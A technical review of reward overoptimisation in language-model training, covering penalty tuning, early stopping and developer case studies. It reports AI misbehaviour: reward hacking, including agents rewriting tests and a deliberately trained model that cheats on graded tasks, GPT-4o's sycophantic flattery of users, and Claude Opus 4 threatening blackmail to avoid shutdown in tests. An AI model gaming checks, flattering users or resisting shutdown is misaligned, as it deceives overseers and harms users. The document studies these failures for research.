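| Judge and familiarity | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
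| Familiarity alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and also raised the peak. On BBH-Hard, accuracy still fell by 7.5 points when Yu and colleagues combined the judge with the penalty. Ignoring the judge worked better on both BBH-Hard and MATH-500. The penalty may therefore help mainly because ordinary-looking answers to these questions are more often correct, which might not hold for tasks where the best answer is unusual. Yu and colleagues trained the familiarity network only on GSM8K, so the BBH-Hard and MATH-500 results also test how well it transfers.

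The developer still has to choose $\lambda$. In another GSM8K test, giving the familiarity measure a fifth of the total weight raised final accuracy from 71.2% to 72.5%, while giving it four fifths raised accuracy to 81.0%. Yu and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew the correct answers. Without such answers, choosing $\lambda$ is as difficult as choosing $n$.

### Ending a run when outside scores fall

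Early stopping requires an evaluation that is independent of the training judge. The developer runs it at regular intervals, ends training when the results get worse, and keeps the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping after two consecutive declines in the evaluation score. The rule is meant for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers.

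In the main test, the rule stopped 99.3% of the runs that were overoptimising and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were overoptimising. The share of computing time spent on training past the peak fell from 34.5% to 26.9%.

However, Zhang and colleagues simulated every training curve, so the test involved no language models. In 60% of the simulated RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it rose steadily apart from noise. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing validation is a test on records of real training runs.

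Real declines can be much smaller. In the rubric experiments of Yang and colleagues, the largest model's medical score fell by only about 3 points from its peak. Noise also affects the rule's accuracy. A win rate from 64 comparisons has a standard error of 0.0625, and the closest noise levels in the simulation were 0.05 and 0.08. At 0.05, the rule wrongly stopped 7% of healthy runs and missed 11% of overoptimising ones. At 0.08, these error rates rose to 12% and 23%.

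A plateau would produce more false alarms than these steadily rising runs. If a model's quality stays constant, its evaluation scores vary only by chance, and six evaluations will contain two consecutive declines 52% of the time. Stopping then loses little if the model would not have improved further, but stopping during a temporary plateau could end a useful run.

Signals that need no trusted labels are easier to obtain but less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that stops training when the training loss levels off. It caught only 38% of overoptimising runs and wrongly stopped 25% of healthy ones. The simulation almost guaranteed this result, because the loss levelled off at similar times in both kinds of run.

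Rising drift is also a poor reason to stop. Lambert shows a run with $\beta=0$ and automatically checked answers in which drift rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing, and describes this as healthy. Growing disagreement between two judges or a sudden change in answer length is a better reason to pause and collect human verdicts to help decide whether to continue.

### The procedures side by side

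| Procedure | What it adjusts | Information needed | Evidence so far | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | β, training length or n | Trusted verdicts on every setting | Works in principle for any curve, but published sweeps are often small | Noise between runs; exaggerated results for the winner |
| Drift controller | β during training | A target drift | Makes runs with different seeds comparable | Wrong target; penalty outweighs the score |
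| Score thresholds | Weight of each judge | A threshold for each judge, found with a trusted measure | Improved results with rule-based scores | Thresholds do not carry over to a new judge |
| DualLoop-DPO | β for each batch | Recorded comparisons and a target drift | One small training run, scored by language models | May raise β when that increases drift |
| Decoding-time mixing | Weight w of the tuned model | Trusted verdicts on each w | Exact for whole answers if the tuned model is the tilt | Token-level error; training that missed the tilt |
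| HedgeTune | n or λ | Judge scores and trusted scores for the same answers | Found the peak when gold scores were plentiful | Too few ratings of top-scoring answers; several turning points |
| Caution | The judge's scores | Prompts, plus correct answers for choosing the penalty | Final accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.5% to 81.1% | Penalises good but unusual answers |
| EvalStop | Training length | Repeated outside evaluations | 98% precision in simulated runs | Small declines, noisy evaluations and plateaus |

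A developer can combine some of these procedures. For example, they could train one model at a fairly small $\beta$, use mixing to produce five strengths at or below that model's, and collect about 900 human comparisons for each. Another 1,000 comparisons of the chosen model on new prompts would then estimate its win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This would take about 5,500 comparisons and one training run, or two if the developer retrains at the chosen strength to avoid running two models.

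## What developers report about their own choices

Developers of well-known models report using simpler methods than most of these procedures. They typically fix a small β, keep the run short and test the model on prompts left out of training. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, many now use no drift penalty. Their papers and public statements show what happened with real products, but seldom show how other settings would have performed.

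### InstructGPT and Llama 2

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, has an appendix with one of the few comparisons of penalty weights that used human ratings. Ratings were best when the weight, β, was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor when it was 0 or 2. The penalty therefore seems to have helped, whereas Bai and colleagues, in the same year, thought that theirs might be unnecessary.

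OpenAI trained InstructGPT's judge on a slightly different standard from the one it used in the final evaluations. For the training data, labellers ranked 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told labellers to give priority to truthfulness and harmlessness. Even a judge that predicted the training labels perfectly would have made mistakes by the later standard.

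Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports more detail. The researchers rescaled the judge's scores to a standard deviation of 1, then set β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. These penalties are weak. If the scores were normally distributed, the exponential tilt would have a drift of $1/(2\times0.01^2)=5{,}000$ nats at β = 0.01, and four times as much at 0.005. Training almost certainly ended long before the drift grew that large, so the length of the run probably determined the optimisation strength. Each run lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers, and the researchers decided when to stop by evaluating the model on held-out prompts.

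The researchers chose between versions mainly by using their latest reward model, and had people evaluate only the major versions. As a check, they also scored answers with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggested that repeatedly updating the models may have helped.

Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT still depended on the judge. It was largest according to Meta's own reward models, which the researchers warned might favour Llama 2. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead shrank, though the latest Llama 2 still won more than 60% of comparisons. When people judged helpfulness, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, which is close to even. The prompts also differed between these tests, so the change of judge may not be the only reason the lead varied.

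Some losses didn't show up in the scores. The third version of Llama 2 improved overall but had more trouble writing rhyming lines, which the researchers noticed by reading its poems. They had trained it only on the best answers from the previous version. They report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the last 400 steps

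*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned mathematics, coding and logic from rewards computed by a program. The program checked the final answer or ran the code against tests, and also checked the format. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers did not use reward models for these tasks because they had found such models easy to exploit in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have needed a lot more computation.

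DeepSeek also wanted the second model, R1, to be good at writing and general questions, where no program can check the answers. R1's last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and the researchers used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. They had found that more steps with such rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits the judge.

In one run against the helpfulness judge, the model's score kept rising while its competitive programming got worse. DeepSeek treats this as reward hacking. But the judge was trained on non-reasoning questions, so the decline could also be a side effect of drift. Limiting the number of training steps would help in either case.

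The preferences used to train that judge came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than from people. The model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the judge would not learn to reward length.

If the batch size stayed at 512, 400 steps would produce about 205,000 answers, some of them to mathematics and coding questions. Llama 2's longest runs used the same number, and Bai and colleagues saw their two judges start to disagree after about 150,000 samples. The models, judges and learning rates all differed, so the similarity between these figures may well be a coincidence. Still, a developer who trains on several million answers scored by a fixed reward model would go far beyond what these teams reported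 as safe.

DeepSeek also used a drift penalty, with β = 0.001, but it replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. This allows much more total drift than a fixed reference. Suppose training reached the exponential tilt before every replacement. Each period would then multiply an answer's weight by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ periods

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

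This is the tilt that a single fixed reference would give at $\beta/k$. R1-Zero's training had 26 such periods. Training is unlikely to reach the tilt in 400 steps when β is so small, so the real effect was surely weaker. But the penalty never limited how far the model could end up from where it began.

### Recipes without a drift penalty

In 2026 some developers removed the penalty. Lambert reports that the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 were trained without it, and that GLM-5's developers dropped it to speed up improvement. He also helped develop TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small penalty made TMax's training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has β = 0. Lambert shows an Olmo run that used β = 0 too, although open-instruct, the software used to train it, currently has a fixed β of 0.05.

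Llama 2 includes its penalty in the reward, while DeepSeek and open-instruct put theirs directly in the loss, so these recipes can't be meaningfully ranked by β.

The penalty is easier to give up in mathematics because a program that compares a final number with the known solution is just as accurate when the derivation looks unfamiliar. The penalty can also hinder learning. R1-Zero learned to write much longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried alternatives, and changes like these can add drift at every token. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 10,000-token solution would drift by 1,000 nats. With β = 0.001 applied to that total, the penalty would be one point, enough to cancel a one-point reward for a correct answer.

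An agent's task may take 20 or more turns, and the model may have been updated several times before the agent finishes. The software that generates the answers can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. According to Lambert, this mismatch now causes more failures than distance from the reference model does. In TMax, instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below 5. Several newer methods therefore ignore tokens for which the two sets of probabilities differ too much. Like PPO's clipping, this does not limit total drift, so optimisation strength depends mainly on how long training lasts.

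### What a program can and cannot check

People who agree that 391 is the product of 17 and 23 can still disagree about which answer reads better. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Emma Jordan, who studies reinforcement learning, makes a similar point about how subjective reading preferences are. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* overstates the case when it claims that mathematics and code avoid the reward hacking problems of RLHF. In his later lecture on regularisation, Lambert describes rewards for such tasks only as "much less prone to overoptimization", which fits the evidence better.

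A program that checks a model's work can be completely reliable yet test something narrower than what the developer cares about. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a correct final answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it or guessed it and made up the reasoning. An agent that can edit files may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code. The problem is older than language models. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that pursued its reward at the expense of other measures of success.

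According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, in August 2026 Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible, to see how bad the effects could get. The model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated readily on graded tasks. It refused harmful requests unrelated to grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, just as the ordinary model did. But the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

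The result shows that a correct checking program is of little use if the task itself is broken. Anthropic chose those tasks for their defects, so the result is not an estimate of how much cheating an ordinary training run would produce. A drift penalty might make the model learn such exploits more slowly, but removing the bad tasks deals with the cause.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew is the best-documented case of a product that went wrong because of its reward. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a much fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

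The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the original reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points lower than an equally good plain one, and each of three changes shifts this difference by 0.2 points in favour of flattery. Flattery still loses 0.3 points after any one change, but gains 0.1 after all three. At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, after one change and by $e$, or about 2.7, after all three. A larger β would make this increase smaller but could not reverse it,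 so the developer has to change the reward.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, including most of those that tested behaviour, but none of the evaluations it required for launch measured sycophancy. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. These tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they shared a weakness with the new reward. Both give flattering responses higher scores if users approve of flattery.

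The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the update's good metrics, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

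OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In the first account, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be closer to true benefit than an immediate thumbs-up, but OpenAI did not explain how it would measure it.

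OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with models trained without each change. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause because people in the experiments rated flattering replies more highly, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect it caused.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial habit to its source, with better evidence. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

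The researchers compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with goblins or gremlins. As mentions increased under the Nerdy instructions, they increased in nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from responses with the instructions to responses without them, which is likely, although it published no comparison with a model trained without the reward.

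Limiting drift would hardly have helped, because if one answer in 10,000 originally mentioned goblins, a 175% rise adds only about 0.0001 nats of drift. The habit also spread to later models through their training examples, because developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning. If a model trained on those examples then serves as the reference model, a drift penalty will tend to preserve the habit.

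OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction to its coding assistant to suppress mentions of goblins.

In tests, Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic at first suspected its post-training methods. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, and says that post-training made it neither worse nor better. If that is right, the behaviour did not come from a reward, and weaker optimisation would not have prevented it.

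### What the accounts leave out

OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and the goblins can help other developers decide which checks to run, but not how strongly to optimise, because none of them gives a value of β, the number of training steps or the weights of the different rewards. *Llama 2* and *DeepSeek-R1* do give settings, but mostly without results for the alternatives. Those settings were good enough for the models that used them, but others might have done better.

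Published failures are also an unusual sample. Users could see the flattery and the goblins, and they complained about both. If a reward had made medical advice slightly less accurate, far fewer people would have noticed, and a company that found the problem would have had little reason to announce it. The number of post-mortems is therefore almost no guide to how often overoptimisation happens.

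The companies also have an interest in giving accounts that end with the cause found and the process improved, because such accounts help their reputations even if they are entirely true. Outside pressure may lead companies to give more detail. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account of the sycophancy "relatively thin" and later welcomed the second as much more detailed.

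Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A method like this might show how much of the GPT-4o update's flattery came from the thumbs signal and how much from the other changes, but only OpenAI has the training data needed to find out.
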